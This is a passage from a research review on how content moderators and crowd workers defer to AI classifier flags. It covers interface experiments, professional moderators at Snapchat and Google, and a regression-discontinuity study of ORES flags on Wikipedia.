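The drop from 68 to 9 percent could reflect deference, but toxic conversations were also much rarer in the new collection, which would leave fewer errors to find. Without reviewers who worked from the conversations alone, these explanations can't be separated. Rahman and colleagues estimate that their finished dataset is 99.90 percent accurate, partly from a further sample in which reviewers again judged whether the model's label was correct. Any errors the reviewers accepted would make that estimate too high. The estimate is also less impressive given that calling every conversation non-toxic would have been 99.2 percent accurate, judged by the dataset's own final labels.

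## Experiments that change the interface or the order of work

A pre-filled label gives the reviewer an answer before she has formed her own. A platform could instead have her decide first, then show her the flag and let her change her decision. It could also show the flag only when she clicks for it, or after a delay. Researchers call all three designs cognitive forcing because each gives a person time to think without seeing the classifier's answer.

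### Deciding before the flag appears

The best experiment on these designs is in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), which analysed the answers of 199 crowd workers. They looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI suggested an answer for every meal. On a quarter of the questions, it missed the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing something else, a mistake workers could catch by looking carefully at the photograph.

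Some workers saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation at once. Others had to decide first, click a button or wait 30 seconds before seeing them, and some had no AI. The table gives the percentage of answers that named the right ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Questions where the AI was wrong | 49 | 8 | 27 |

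Forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, but it recovered less than half of the accuracy people lost by seeing the wrong suggestion. A 19-point gain on the quarter of questions the AI got wrong would by itself have raised overall accuracy by nearly five points, but overall accuracy rose by only one. People in the forcing designs must therefore have scored roughly five points lower when the AI was right. If those rates held elsewhere, forcing would lower overall accuracy once the AI was right more than about four times in five.

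The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer deciding first to clicking or waiting. People may only need to take in the facts before they see the suggestion. In *Bias by Necessity* (2026), people stayed closer to a suggested number when they saw it before the background information than when they saw it afterwards. On an index where 0 means repeating the suggestion and 1 means moving as far from it as the true value, they averaged 0.51 when the suggestion came first and 0.68 when it came second. (The reported effect size, d = 0.52, is too small for those averages, which imply nearly 0.8.) Showing moderators the post a few seconds before the flag might weaken anchoring in the same way, without requiring a first decision.

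Other attempts at forcing have failed. Participants in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) had to write their own response before they saw the AI's, but this did not offset the AI's errors. They relied on the AI more when they no longer had to write first, perhaps to save effort. Moderators who had to decide first on some posts might rely more on the flag for the rest. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

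People can also end up defending their first decision. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) includes a small exploratory analysis of 27 people who had disagreed with an AI. For each additional point of confidence in their own answer, on a five-point scale, their odds of switching to the AI's answer were 42 percent lower. This tendency helps if a reviewer is confident about the posts she understands and unsure about the rest, but a reviewer who is confident and wrong will reject correct flags.

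None of these experiments involved moderation, where asking reviewers to decide before they see the classifier's verdict has a further problem. If every post in the queue was flagged, reviewers know the verdict even when the screen hides it. To avoid this, the platform would have to mix in unflagged posts, which would also take reviewers' time.

The second look need not add much time. The reviewer in the earlier example disagreed with 26 of every 100 flags at 90 percent precision, and she would need to recheck only those. If a second look took as long as the first, her work would take 26 percent longer. Most of those 26 flags would be correct, though, so she would still have to pick out the wrong ones.

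### Asking or waiting for the machine's view

A button that reveals the flag adds almost no time when the reviewer doesn't press it. But she might press it every time out of habit, which would make it an ordinary flag with an extra click. A delay is more reliable but slows the work. Moderators at Snapchat spent about 18 seconds on a whole post, so the 30-second delay in the meal experiment would take longer than the review itself. A shorter delay might work, but Buçinca and colleagues report results only for 30 seconds.

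Their participants found the forcing designs more complex than being shown the AI's suggestion immediately. When the AI was wrong, people performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so moderators allowed to choose their own interface might pick the one that leads them to catch the fewest errors.

Buçinca and colleagues also conclude that forcing mostly helps people who enjoy thinking hard, whom they identified with a short questionnaire. This holds for the full task, which included finding the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised full-task accuracy from 2 to 11 percent among those people and from 3 to 6 percent among the rest, and only the first change was significant. On the simpler question of which ingredient to remove, both groups improved by about 20 percentage points. A yes-or-no decision about a post is closer to the simpler question, so the benefit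 of forcing may differ less between moderators than the paper's conclusion implies.

A compromise is to use forcing only where it is most likely to help. Both *To Trust or to Think* and *Emerging Reliance Behaviors* recommend reserving it for selected cases, such as those where the AI is unsure. The platform could show high-scoring flags immediately and hold back the others until the reviewer had decided. But she would soon learn that an immediate flag meant a high score, and might stop reading those posts.

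### Hiding or blurring the score

A precise score may look more authoritative than a bare flag. The closest comparison comes from fact-checking experiments in *Human-AI Complementarity*, where Jain, Bridgers and colleagues varied what people saw while judging 280 sentences for which the AI's confidence in its verdict was low.

Without help, people judged 71.3 percent of the sentences correctly when the AI had been right about them and 61.5 percent when it had been wrong. Showing people search results and quotations, with no verdict or score, raised their accuracy to 79.3 percent when the AI had been right. When it had been wrong, their accuracy was 64.0 percent, a change that could be due to chance. Showing the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 85 percent when the AI had been right, but significantly lowered it when the AI had been wrong. Evidence without a verdict was the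 only help that improved accuracy when the AI was right without reducing it when the AI was wrong.

It is less clear whether the score itself does harm. People did significantly worse on cases the AI got wrong when they saw its verdict with a confidence level than when they had no help (p = 0.042), while the effect of a verdict alone narrowly missed significance. That doesn't establish that the two screens differed from each other. The confidence level also appeared as a range and a percentage together, as in "low (65%)", so the experiments don't show whether a range alone would be safer. A range hides small differences that a reviewer might overinterpret, but it also creates artificial jumps, because 0.79 and 0.81 can fall in different ranges.

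The same raters later did more of this work, and their unaided accuracy across all the sentences rose from 75.1 to 82.7 percent. By then the quotations no longer helped them on the doubtful sentences, and the full display with verdict and confidence made them less accurate. A display that helps crowd workers might therefore slow or mislead professional moderators, who have far more practice.

A platform can also use the AI's confidence score without showing it to anyone. Jain and colleagues accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62 percent and otherwise took a majority vote of people who had judged alone. This method was right 89.3 percent of the time, compared with 87.7 percent for the AI alone and 80.6 percent for majority votes on everything. Giving people the quotations raised its accuracy to 91.3 percent. Only 15 percent of the sentences needed human judgment, and people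 were more accurate than the AI on those sentences. The approach depends on the score reflecting how often the AI is right, and on people not having difficulty with the same cases as the AI.

Another option is to show the model's two most likely answers. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, this raised accuracy by 17.4 points on questions the model had answered correctly. On questions the model had answered incorrectly, the gain was 5.3 points and could have been due to chance. Showing both answers gives the reviewer no information when the only options are "violation" and "no violation", but it could help her choose between two policies.

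### Planting wrong flags

A platform can measure deference without waiting for users to appeal by putting posts with known answers into the queue and recording how reviewers handle them. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, propose such tests for human checkers in general. Similarly, software testers already plant faults, and nuclear reactor operators practise on simulated emergencies.

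Gan and Gan stress that a test must count false alarms as well as misses, since a person who rejects everything catches every error. For a queue of flags, their measure of a reviewer's ability to tell right from wrong would be

d′ = z(share of wrong flags overridden) − z(share of correct flags overridden),

where z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, 50 percent becomes 0 and 5 percent becomes −1.645.

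Suppose one reviewer overrides 50 percent of wrong flags and 5 percent of correct ones, while another overrides 79 percent and 20 percent. Both have a d′ of about 1.65, so they are about equally good at telling wrong flags from correct ones, but the second is more willing to override. Out of 100 flags with ten wrong, the second reviewer catches about eight mistakes and releases 18 violations, while the first catches five and releases four or five. A design change that only makes reviewers more sceptical will raise the percentage of wrong flags they override without changing d′.

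Measuring d′ reliably takes many posts. With 100 wrong flags and 100 correct ones, its standard error is about 0.25, so a gap of less than about 0.7 between two reviewers could easily be due to chance. Reviewing those 200 posts takes an hour at 18 seconds a post. But if the platform hides one planted flag among every 50 posts, a reviewer needs about 25 hours to review the 5,000 posts that contain 100 planted flags.

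The choice of planted posts matters as much as their number. Planting mistaken flags on recipes would show only that reviewers can catch obvious mistakes. To learn whether they would clear the remark about the uncle, the platform has to plant other posts that quote an insult to condemn it.

Planted flags might also help moderators notice harmless posts by making them less rare in the queue. In Wolfe and colleagues' search task, people missed a smaller share of targets when targets were more common. A platform with one wrong flag per hundred could raise the rate to one in ten by planting ten more for every hundred, which would add 10 percent to the workload. This benefit is a guess until somebody measures it in a text queue, and obviously wrong flags could also cause algorithm aversion.

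Gan and Gan also offer a benchmark for the reviewer and classifier together. When two sources of evidence are independent, the square of their combined d′ is the sum of the squares of their separate d′ values. Suppose a reviewer working alone finds half of the violations, a classifier finds 80 percent, and each wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless posts. Together they should find 91 percent of violations at the same false-alarm rate. If they find fewer, they may be relying on the same clues, or the reviewer may be deferring to the classifier instead of using her own judgment. Some shortfall is normal if she sees only a flag instead of a score.

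### A second reviewer who starts afresh

In blind second review, a second reviewer judges the post without seeing the flag or the first reviewer's decision, and a third settles any disagreement. The flag can then mislead only the first reviewer.

The best evidence for blind review is still the survey research by Lyberg and colleagues, in which blind checking caught more errors but cost more. On a moderation platform, blind review of every post would roughly double the work, and resolving disagreements would add more. A platform could limit this work by reviewing only a random sample, or only the removals with the most serious consequences.

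Two reviewers can make the same mistakes even when the second doesn't see the first's decision. If each would uphold 20 percent of wrong flags, and their errors are independent, both will uphold only 4 percent. If they both misread the same sarcastic posts, the figure stays close to 20 percent. Choosing a second reviewer who knows the dialect or the community may therefore matter more than hiding the first decision from her.

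Another design shows the first reviewer a second opinion. In three randomised experiments, *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) found that people who always saw another opinion next to an AI's advice relied less on the advice when it was wrong, but also rejected more of it when it was good. It made no difference whether the opinion came from a peer or another AI. When people could choose whether to ask a peer, they sometimes avoided rejecting more good advice. Optional second opinions would also cost less than compulsory ones, but a reviewer who confidently misreads a post has no reason to ask for one.

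Blind reviews could also keep moderators in practice. Gan and Gan suggest that organisations set a minimum amount of unaided checking. They model this on the rule that American reactor operators must work at least five 12-hour or seven 8-hour shifts a quarter to keep an active licence.

### Writing rules instead of checking posts

Conditional delegation removes people from decisions about individual comments. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues asked crowd workers to decide in advance where to trust a toxicity classifier. A worker might add the word "idiot" as a rule. The system would then report every comment that contained "idiot" and that the classifier labeled toxic, and leave the rest alone.

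The researchers compared this with two simpler methods. One used only the classifier. The other imitated AutoModerator, a tool that Reddit's volunteer moderators use to report every comment containing a chosen word, regardless of a classifier's output.

Each of the 240 workers could search for a word, browse the comments that contained it and decide whether to add it. Most also saw the classifier's verdict on each comment. Some of them also saw the words behind the verdict highlighted, and others saw the highlights and a list of the words the classifier relied on most. Workers who wrote AutoModerator-style rules saw only the comments. Everyone had to write at least ten rules and could earn a bonus for rules that reported many toxic comments and few harmless ones.

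Half of the workers reviewed comments from Wikipedia, the site the classifier was trained on, and the rest reviewed comments from Reddit, which it was not trained on. The classifier's F1 score fell from about 0.8 on Wikipedia to 0.6 on Reddit. Even with a threshold of 0.93, only 58 percent of its Reddit flags were correct. The researchers had once tried a version of the model on a Reddit forum, but the moderators asked them to shut it down because it wrongly flagged so many comments.

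On both sites, the workers' rules significantly improved precision where they applied. This is encouraging because the workers had no answer key and little experience of moderation. On Wikipedia, their rules also beat the AutoModerator-style rules, but so did the classifier alone. On Reddit, the workers' rules did no better than the AutoModerator-style rules, and workers who saw the classifier's word list did worse.

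The difference comes from how much the classifier improved on matching a word alone. On Wikipedia it was good at distinguishing "you" in a personal attack from "you" as a simple form of address, so even that common word made a useful rule. On Reddit a few slurs were so reliably toxic that reporting every comment containing them worked about as well as consulting the classifier. A common swear word was less reliable there because people also used it in harmless comments. More than half of the Reddit workers who saw the classifier's verdicts still chose that word as a rule, but it wasn't among the ten most popular rules for those who worked without the classifier. Lai and colleagues think the word list led people to adopt its entries without checking them. The two sites differed in their language as well as in how unfamiliar their data was to the classifier, so unfamiliar data may not fully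 explain the difference.

A system can also reach higher precision more easily if it is allowed to ignore difficult cases. The researchers did not count toxic comments outside the rules as misses, reasoning that volunteer moderators can't deal with everything. A platform with a legal duty to remove certain posts could not ignore those comments as easily, and would need people or another classifier to handle them.

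Workers wrote their rules in about ten minutes, whereas a moderator who spent 18 seconds on each of the 22,000 Reddit comments would need about 110 hours. But each rule also decides cases that nobody has read. If someone adds "parasites" after browsing a page of real insults, the system will report the remark about the uncle and every similar post the classifier misreads. If they see several such posts while browsing, they can leave the word out and prevent all of those errors.

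### Softening the words

In *HateBuffer*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) changed the post itself to protect moderators from the strain of reading abuse. Their 80 participants in South Korea, 11 of whom had moderated an online community, judged 100 news comments, half of them hateful. One group read the original text with the target and the offensive words marked. A second saw a grey box over the target. A third saw milder wording from the language model GPT-4o, and a fourth saw both changes but could click to reveal the original. The researchers also marked words in the harmless comments so that the marks would not reveal which comments were hateful.

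The figures in the second-to-last column are not in the paper. They follow from the other two percentages, because half of the comments were harmless.

| What the group saw | Correct decisions | Hateful comments deleted | Harmless comments deleted | Minutes for 100 comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 79% | 62% | about 4% | 18.1 |
| Target hidden | 75% | 54% | about 4% | 18.1 |
| Wording softened | 80% | 67% | about 7% | 26.1 |
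| Both, with originals on request | 79% | 71% | about 13% | 25.2 |

Neither accuracy nor the share of hateful comments deleted differed significantly between the groups. Participants' mood fell and their fatigue rose by similar amounts whatever they had read, even though people with altered text rated the comments as less hateful and three-quarters of those who saw softened wording felt that it protected them. Participants spent about 40 percent longer on the softened comments and often tried to work out the original words. Park and colleagues suggest that this extra time may have cancelled the benefit.

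Those guesses could lead people to delete harmless posts. One participant in the softened-wording group said she often deleted comments "based on imagining the worst-case scenario". People in the group with both changes deleted about three times as many harmless comments as those who read the original text, even though they could click to see the original. This difference did not show up in overall accuracy. The researchers did not test it, and with 20 people in each group it may be due to chance.

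The experiment didn't show participants a classifier's verdict, so it can't measure how many wrong flags they would have caught. The alterations may remove evidence a reviewer needs, depending on which words contain it. A reviewer can clear the remark about the uncle with "immigrants" hidden and "parasites" softened, because "My uncle says" and "I left the table" remain. But if a comment calls somebody incompetent, she may need to know whether the target is a minister or an ethnic group. Softening a slur can also hide that the writer belongs to the group and is using its own slang. Revealing the original solves this only if reviewers click, and one participant did so only twice because the originals were stressful to read.

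### The designs compared

In the table, "AI wrong" and "AI right" refer to wrong and correct advice in tasks other than moderation, used as a stand-in for wrong and correct flags. A blank cell means the evidence described here includes no measurement.

| Design change | Effect on wrong flags caught | Effect on correct flags wrongly overturned | Time cost | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
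| Decide first, ask or wait | Correct answers rose from 8% to 27% when AI wrong | About 5 points more errors when AI right (calculated) | 30 seconds per item for the wait | Crowd experiment on meals |
| Evidence shown, verdict and score hidden | No significant change from working unaided when AI wrong | Errors fell from 28.7% to 20.7% when AI right, compared with working unaided | | Crowd experiments on fact-checking |
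| Score shown only as a range | | | | |
| Planted wrong flags | | | | Proposal |
| Blind second review | More errors found | | Higher cost | Survey coding |
| Second opinion always shown | Less reliance on wrong advice | More rejection of good advice | | Randomised experiments outside moderation |
| Conditional delegation | Higher precision than the classifier alone | | About 10 minutes to write the rules | Crowd experiment on moderation |
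| Target hidden | | | None | Simulated moderation |
| Wording softened, with or without originals on request | | | About 40% longer | Simulated moderation |

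## Studies of professional moderators

Few of the people who tested those designs had moderated content for a living. Paid moderators know the rules and have handled thousands of flags, so they might catch mistakes that crowd workers miss. But researchers rarely get to run experiments with them. The main measurements come from one experiment at Snapchat and one pilot at Google, and most of the other evidence comes from interviews with moderators.

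### Twenty-five moderators at Snapchat

Calabrese and colleagues tested whether explanations make professional moderators faster. Each of their 25 moderators judged 2,400 posts, 800 on each of three screens. One screen showed the post alone. Another added a stock paragraph with the rule the post supposedly broke. The third tagged phrases in the post with their roles, such as "target" or "dehumanising comparison". All the moderators had reviewed abusive language before, and none were new hires. They had to decide whether the post broke the policy, not whether the explanation was right, and they knew the researchers were timing them.

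No moderator saw the same post twice in the main experiment. The researchers varied the order of the screens and rotated three sets of 800 posts among them, so no screen had an easier set.

The explanations came from an existing human-labelled dataset because the best available model for this kind of tagging was too unreliable, with an F1 score of about 0.53. The researchers then added mistakes. In each set of 800 posts, 80 posts that broke no rule came with an explanation of why they broke one, and another 80 that did break a rule came with a wrong explanation.

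One of the harmless posts read "Women like me are scum? Shut up". The original tags marked "Shut up" as the writer's rejection of the insult. The researchers deleted that label and left "are scum" marked as a dehumanising comparison. In a rule-breaking post that called Muslim countries "full of terrorists", they moved the target tag to the writer's trans boyfriend. They edited these errors by hand to make them plausible, fearing that obvious ones would teach moderators to ignore the explanations.

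The table compares each kind of explanation with the post alone. Figures outside the first row are counts out of 25 moderators. The last three rows come from a survey after the experiment.

| | Rule text | Tagged phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in time per post | +0.02 seconds (not significant) | −1.34 seconds |
| Significantly faster | 5 | 9 |
| No significant change | 13 | 13 |
| Significantly slower | 7 | 3 |
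| Said they used it consistently | 2 | 15 |
| Said they looked only when in doubt | 20 | 8 |
| Said they ignored it | 3 | 2 |

The tags cut the average time per post, 18.14 seconds, by 7.4 percent, which saves about 18 minutes over 800 posts. All three moderators who slowed down with tags had seen the tagged posts first, when they may still have been getting used to the material. Twelve of the 25 moderators said that the posts differed from the ones they usually review. Of the 16 who saw the tags later, seven became significantly faster and none slower.

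Neither kind of explanation significantly changed accuracy on all posts together, on harmless posts, or on violations with wrong explanations.

### How much deference the experiment could have missed

The test for deference depends on the 80 harmless posts that each moderator saw on each screen, which makes 2,000 judgments per screen. The violations with wrong explanations can't show over-reliance, because a moderator who accepted the flag without thinking would still have been right. They could only show whether a wrong explanation led moderators to reject a correct flag.

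A simple comparison of two sets of 2,000 judgments could detect a change of about three percentage points. If the researchers compared moderators' individual scores, they could probably have detected only a larger change, because moderators differed considerably from one another. A drop in accuracy as large as the one in the meal experiment would have been obvious. But if explanations had led moderators to uphold two more wrong flags in every hundred, the researchers would probably have missed it.

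All three screens also introduced every post as reported, so moderators always knew that someone or something had flagged it. The experiment therefore measured only the effect of adding an explanation, not the effect of the flag itself.

The crowd-made answer key is another weakness. It followed a research codebook, and the researchers relabelled some posts as violations because social media rules also ban threats against people outside protected groups. On the plainest screen, the lowest-scoring moderator agreed with the key on 73.13 percent of posts. Even if this moderator disagreed with the key on all 80 harmless posts, he or she must have cleared at least 135 of the 720 posts labelled as violations, or nearly one in five. The moderator may have relied too little on correct flags, or the crowd's labels may not match the policy Snapchat's moderators apply. If some of the "harmless" posts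 did break that policy, moderators who upheld those flags were right, and the test for deference is weaker than it appears.

Conditions in the experiment also differed from those at work. The moderators knew they were in a study, and no user would lose a post because of their decisions. They may have read more carefully than usual to make a good impression, or hurried because they knew they were being timed.

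The survey suggests that wrong explanations might still influence moderators, most likely on difficult posts, because most moderators said they looked at the rule text only when in doubt. An average over all 80 harmless posts could hide such an effect. Moderators said they were usually unsure because of slang, unfamiliar words or symbols, or missing cultural context, none of which stock rule text explains. Even with the tags, which 21 of the 25 preferred, moderators said they still needed to read the post for context.

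### Two weeks of highlighted keywords at Google

Thomas, Kelley and colleagues (2024), in *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content*, tested a similar display during real work. Google's professional reviewers, called raters, were handling user reports under more than 20 policies. About 90 percent of these reports were mistaken, so raters mostly saw harmless posts, whereas Snapchat's moderators had mostly seen violations. For two weeks, raters who volunteered saw keywords highlighted in each post. PaLM 2, a language model, had picked the keywords to explain its verdict.

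The raters' recall (the share of violations they found) was 9 percentage points higher than in their previous two weeks of work, and their precision (the share of their "violation" decisions that were right) was 11 points higher. They took about as long as before.

The gain in precision is indirect evidence against heavy deference. Thomas and colleagues had deliberately simplified the policies for this queue so that the model would miss few violations. For example, a rule against dehumanising people because of their race might become a rule against talking about anyone's race. A model given such broad instructions flags many harmless posts. If the highlights came from the same instructions, raters who simply followed the highlights would have marked more harmless posts as violations, and their precision should have fallen.

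The study had no comparison group working without highlights during the same two weeks, so practice or a different mix of posts could explain part of the improvement. Raters who volunteer for a new tool may also use it more thoughtfully than colleagues who have no choice. Thomas and colleagues mention the risk that raters will be biased towards agreeing with the model, but they don't report separately how raters did when the model was wrong.

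The reported significance is also hard to reconcile with the queue's violation rate. The researchers report p < 0.001 for both gains, with more than 500 posts from each period. If only one post in ten broke a rule, each sample contained roughly 50 violations, too few for a nine-point change in recall to be that significant in an ordinary test. The samples may have had a higher share of violations than the queue, or several raters may have judged each post.

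The paper also shows how hard it can be to tell whether a professional or a model is right when they disagree. The researchers compared PaLM 2's verdicts with 80,000 earlier decisions by Google's raters across four policies, and the two differed 7.4 percent of the time. The researchers then judged 400 of these disagreements themselves, siding with the raters in 48 percent and the model in 42 percent. They lacked the context to decide the rest. On hate speech, they sided with the model slightly more often than with the raters, by 49 to 43 percent. In one such case, a rater seems to have missed that "88" was a Nazi reference.

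The researchers are not trained policy experts, so their verdicts aren't final either. But if those verdicts are roughly right, a moderator who changed her answer whenever she disagreed with this model would correct nearly as many mistakes as she introduced.

### What moderators say about machine suggestions

In interviews, moderators describe disregarding AI suggestions rather than deferring to them. In *AI is replacing online moderators, but it's bad at the job* (2025), a Bloomberg report carried by The Star, 12 of the 13 professionals interviewed said the AI tools they had to use made their work harder. Zhanerke Kadenova, who works for a contractor in Kazakhstan, said the AI's suggestions were wrong about 80 percent of the time and that she and her colleagues "don't even look at them".

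Kevin, a pseudonymous moderator of TikTok videos from sub-Saharan Africa, estimated that the system failed up to 70 percent of the time. In a video of a car dashboard, it once pointed to the low fuel gauge instead of the speedometer, which read 200 kilometres an hour. Unlike Kadenova, he corrects its mistakes and adds detailed labels, although this takes time from more urgent work and he believes he is training his replacement.

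These accounts are useful evidence of how moderators regard their tools, but poor evidence of how often they defer. Moderators can report the wrong suggestions they rejected, but usually not the ones they accepted, because they thought those were right. A moderator who has stopped looking at suggestions also can't tell whether they have improved. The failure rates are estimates from memory by people who fear that AI will take their jobs.

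The tools they describe are also much less accurate than the classifiers moderators would be tempted to defer to. It is sensible to ignore a system that is wrong 70 or 80 percent of the time, but the same moderators might behave quite differently with flags that are right 95 percent of the time. Kevin's examples also concern details within a video more than the final decision to remove it. He could reject a label on a dashboard but still accept an automated decision about the whole video.

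People can also blame the AI for mistakes it didn't make. Ruckenstein and Lehtiniemi (2020) describe such a case in *Automating Society Report 2020*. After Suomi24, a large Finnish discussion forum, introduced automated moderation, messages began to disappear apparently at random, and users concluded that a dysfunctional AI was sabotaging their conversations. The removals probably came from bugs in the forum's own technical system. Moderators who see only the result could make the same mistake when they estimate how often the AI fails.

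Suomi24's division of work also leaves less room for deference. Its model, built from moderators' past decisions, accepts or rejects most posts automatically and can refer borderline cases, or posts unlike those it was trained on, to a person. A referral indicates that the model's classification is uncertain, so it gives the moderator less of a verdict to copy than a flag does. But Ruckenstein and Lehtiniemi did not report interviews with moderators or measure how they handled these referrals.

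Professional moderators may welcome automation more when it helps them search than when it gives them a decision to follow. In *Hybrid moderation in the newsroom* (Waterschoot, 2023), moderators chose comments to feature on a news site from a model's recommendations, and found suitable ones in all but one of the lists they assessed. Accepting a recommendation doesn't mean that the moderator has missed an error, though, because several comments under an article may deserve to be featured.

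### Do professionals defer less than crowd workers?

The Snapchat results look better than most of the crowd results. Tags made the professionals faster, while written explanations slowed the crowd workers in *BiasX*. Wrong explanations had no detectable effect on the moderators' accuracy, but GPT-3's arguments for the wrong side did shift crowd ratings. However, the studies also differed in what they showed participants. A paragraph arguing that a particular tweet is hateful is probably more persuasive than a stock rule, so crowd workers might have resisted the stock rule too.

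No one appears to have tested both groups on the same moderation screen. The closest comparison comes from education. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 crowd workers to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, which training materials define as praise for specific effort instead of a vague "good job". Everyone judged 20 responses without AI, 20 with a label from GPT-4, and further sets with explanations. The researchers arranged for four of the 20 labels in each set to be wrong.

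The table gives the percentage of wrong answers. The second row is a calculation from the first row and each group's overall accuracy.

| | Tutors, no AI | Tutors, AI label | Crowd, no AI | Crowd, AI label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 51.6 | 66.0 | 53.6 | 75.5 |
| When the AI was right | 25.1 | 20.6 | 22.4 | 13.4 |

Wrong labels raised the tutors' error rate by about 14 points and the crowd workers' by 22. Correct labels lowered the tutors' error rate by four to five points and the crowd workers' by nine. The tutors were harder to influence in both directions, so they seem to have resisted the AI in general rather than been especially good at spotting its mistakes. Because the AI was usually right, this resistance lowered their accuracy. With the label alone, the tutors scored 70.3 percent and the crowd workers 74.2 percent, a difference that was not quite statistically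 significant.

The tutors may not have been experts at this task. Without AI they were no more accurate than the crowd workers (69.6 versus 71.4 percent). They were also 17 years younger on average, which might affect how people treat advice from a machine. Each person saw only four wrong labels on each screen, so the gap between 14 and 22 points could also be due to chance. The experiment shows that wrong labels can still mislead people with professional training, but not how much a moderator's better knowledge of the rules would help.

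Explanations also affected tutors and Snapchat moderators differently. Tutors took about 6 seconds per response with a label alone and 11 when the AI also highlighted words. Across both groups, written reasons increased over-reliance on the AI, while highlighting had no significant effect.

### Knowing the rules and meeting the target

There are good reasons to expect moderators to do better than the tutors did. A moderator who knows the policy by heart can check a flag against it without looking anything up. If people check a machine more when checking is easy, as the maze experiments suggest, she should check more often than someone who learned the rules that morning. She may also form her own view before she reads the explanation, and she has probably seen the classifier mistake a quoted insult for a real one many times. These advantages shrink when a post contains slang she doesn't know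 or refers to events she hasn't heard of.

Routine can also discourage moderators from using what they know. For *Unveiling* (2026), Gebrekidan interviewed 11 current and former TikTok moderators and related staff in London before the company's layoffs of August 2025. A branch of the Communication Workers Union supported the work, and some of the staff were trying to unionise. Interviewees described a target of 1,000 videos a day that later became 172 an hour, or about 21 seconds per video. Moderators mostly watched at double speed. The pressure may be growing elsewhere too. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that Meta planned to cut its use of outside moderators, and employees quoted by Harrison Dupré say that some remaining teams have half their former staff.

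TikTok's moderators also had to keep their accuracy above 90 percent. One said that scoring below 90 at least three times in a row could put a worker on a performance improvement plan, which he saw as a way to get rid of people.

Gebrekidan reports little about AI suggestions, but such a target could reward deference in a queue of flagged posts. If 92 percent of the flags are right, a moderator who confirms all of them without reading scores 92 percent and works as fast as the screen allows. A colleague who ignores the flags, reads every post and judges 88 percent correctly will catch seven of the eight wrong flags in every hundred. But she will also wrongly clear about 11 violations, miss the accuracy target and probably miss the speed target.

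Overriding a flag can also carry a personal risk. When TikTok moderators disagreed about a post, a quality analyst decided the case, and the same moderator said that such cases had recently begun to count automatically towards improvement plans. If most moderators uphold a wrong flag, the one who overrides it creates the disagreement and may have to spend time defending a correct decision while the others continue with their queues.

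## A natural experiment on Wikipedia

Wikipedia's patrollers are volunteers who check recent edits without hourly targets and can ignore any flag. TeBlunthuis and colleagues used the public edit history of 23 language editions, from January 2019 to March 2020, to measure how flags affected this work. The way the software placed flags allowed something close to a randomised experiment, although the flags were not assigned at random.

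### Dots beside the edits

A machine-learning service called ORES scores each edit for how likely it is to be damaging. It was trained partly on edits that volunteers had labelled without seeing who made them. A separate tool, RCFilters, compares the score with several thresholds and marks edits with coloured dots in the list of recent changes and in a patroller's watchlist of chosen pages. Patrollers can also filter the list by the categories these thresholds define. The tool doesn't revert edits itself.

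Orange and red dots appear by default, while yellow dots, the mildest warning, appear only if a patroller turns them on. The list also shows whether the editor was logged in and whether they have a user page, Wikipedia's version of a profile.

Flagged edits are worse on average than unflagged ones, so comparing all flagged edits with all unflagged ones would be a poor test of the dots' effect. The researchers therefore used only edits with scores within 0.03 of a threshold. If the orange threshold is 0.60, for example, an edit that scores 0.601 gets an orange dot and one that scores 0.599 does not, though they are almost equally likely to be damaging. If patrollers revert edits just above the threshold much more often than those just below it, the dot is the likely reason.

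This method is called regression discontinuity. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) applies it to the score a user-written note needs to be published on X, and describes it as contrasting "near hits" with "near misses".

Even within that narrow range, edits with higher scores are slightly worse, so the model has to separate a gradual rise in reverts from a sudden jump. In simplified form, it is

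log-odds of a revert = a + b·d + τ·F + c·d·F.

Here d is the edit's score minus the threshold, and F is 1 if the edit is flagged and 0 if it isn't. The baseline a differs between language editions, b is the slope below the threshold, and c is the change in that slope above it. The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). At the threshold d is zero, so flagged and unflagged edits differ only by τ. At the yellow threshold τ was 1.23, which multiplies the odds of a revert by about 3.4 and raises a 5.65 percent chance to about 17 percent.

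TeBlunthuis and colleagues counted an edit as reverted if another user restored the earlier version of the page within 48 hours. Their method assumes that editors can't adjust their edits to score just under a threshold, and that only the flag changes at the threshold. They consider such evasion very unlikely. The second assumption is doubtful at the red threshold, because bots on some language editions automatically revert edits that cross it. The researchers excluded edits made by bots, but a bot could still have reverted a person's edit.

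### How much a dot changed

The table shows the model's estimates for English Wikipedia, with 95 percent intervals. The last column is calculated from the midpoints of those intervals.

| Threshold | Reverted just below | Reverted just above | Share of reverts just above that the flag accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow, "maybe damaging" | 5.5–5.8% | 16.8–17.7% | 67% |
| Orange, "likely damaging" | 24.3–25.8% | 46.1–48.7% | 47% |
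| Red, "very likely damaging" | 72.1–73.5% | 79.5–81% | 9% |

These effects are very large given that the only cue was a coloured dot. Patrollers still left more than half of the edits just above the orange threshold in place, so they didn't revert everything the software marked. But some of those edits may have stayed because nobody opened them, so they can't all be counted as overrides.

The jump at the red threshold is the smallest, probably because edits just below it already had an orange dot and nearly three-quarters of them were reverted. Bots may also account for some of the seven points.

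The yellow jump is harder to explain. Patrollers who kept the default settings saw no yellow dots, so those who had changed them must have made all of the nearly 12 extra reverts per hundred edits. A small group of very active patrollers could conceivably do that.

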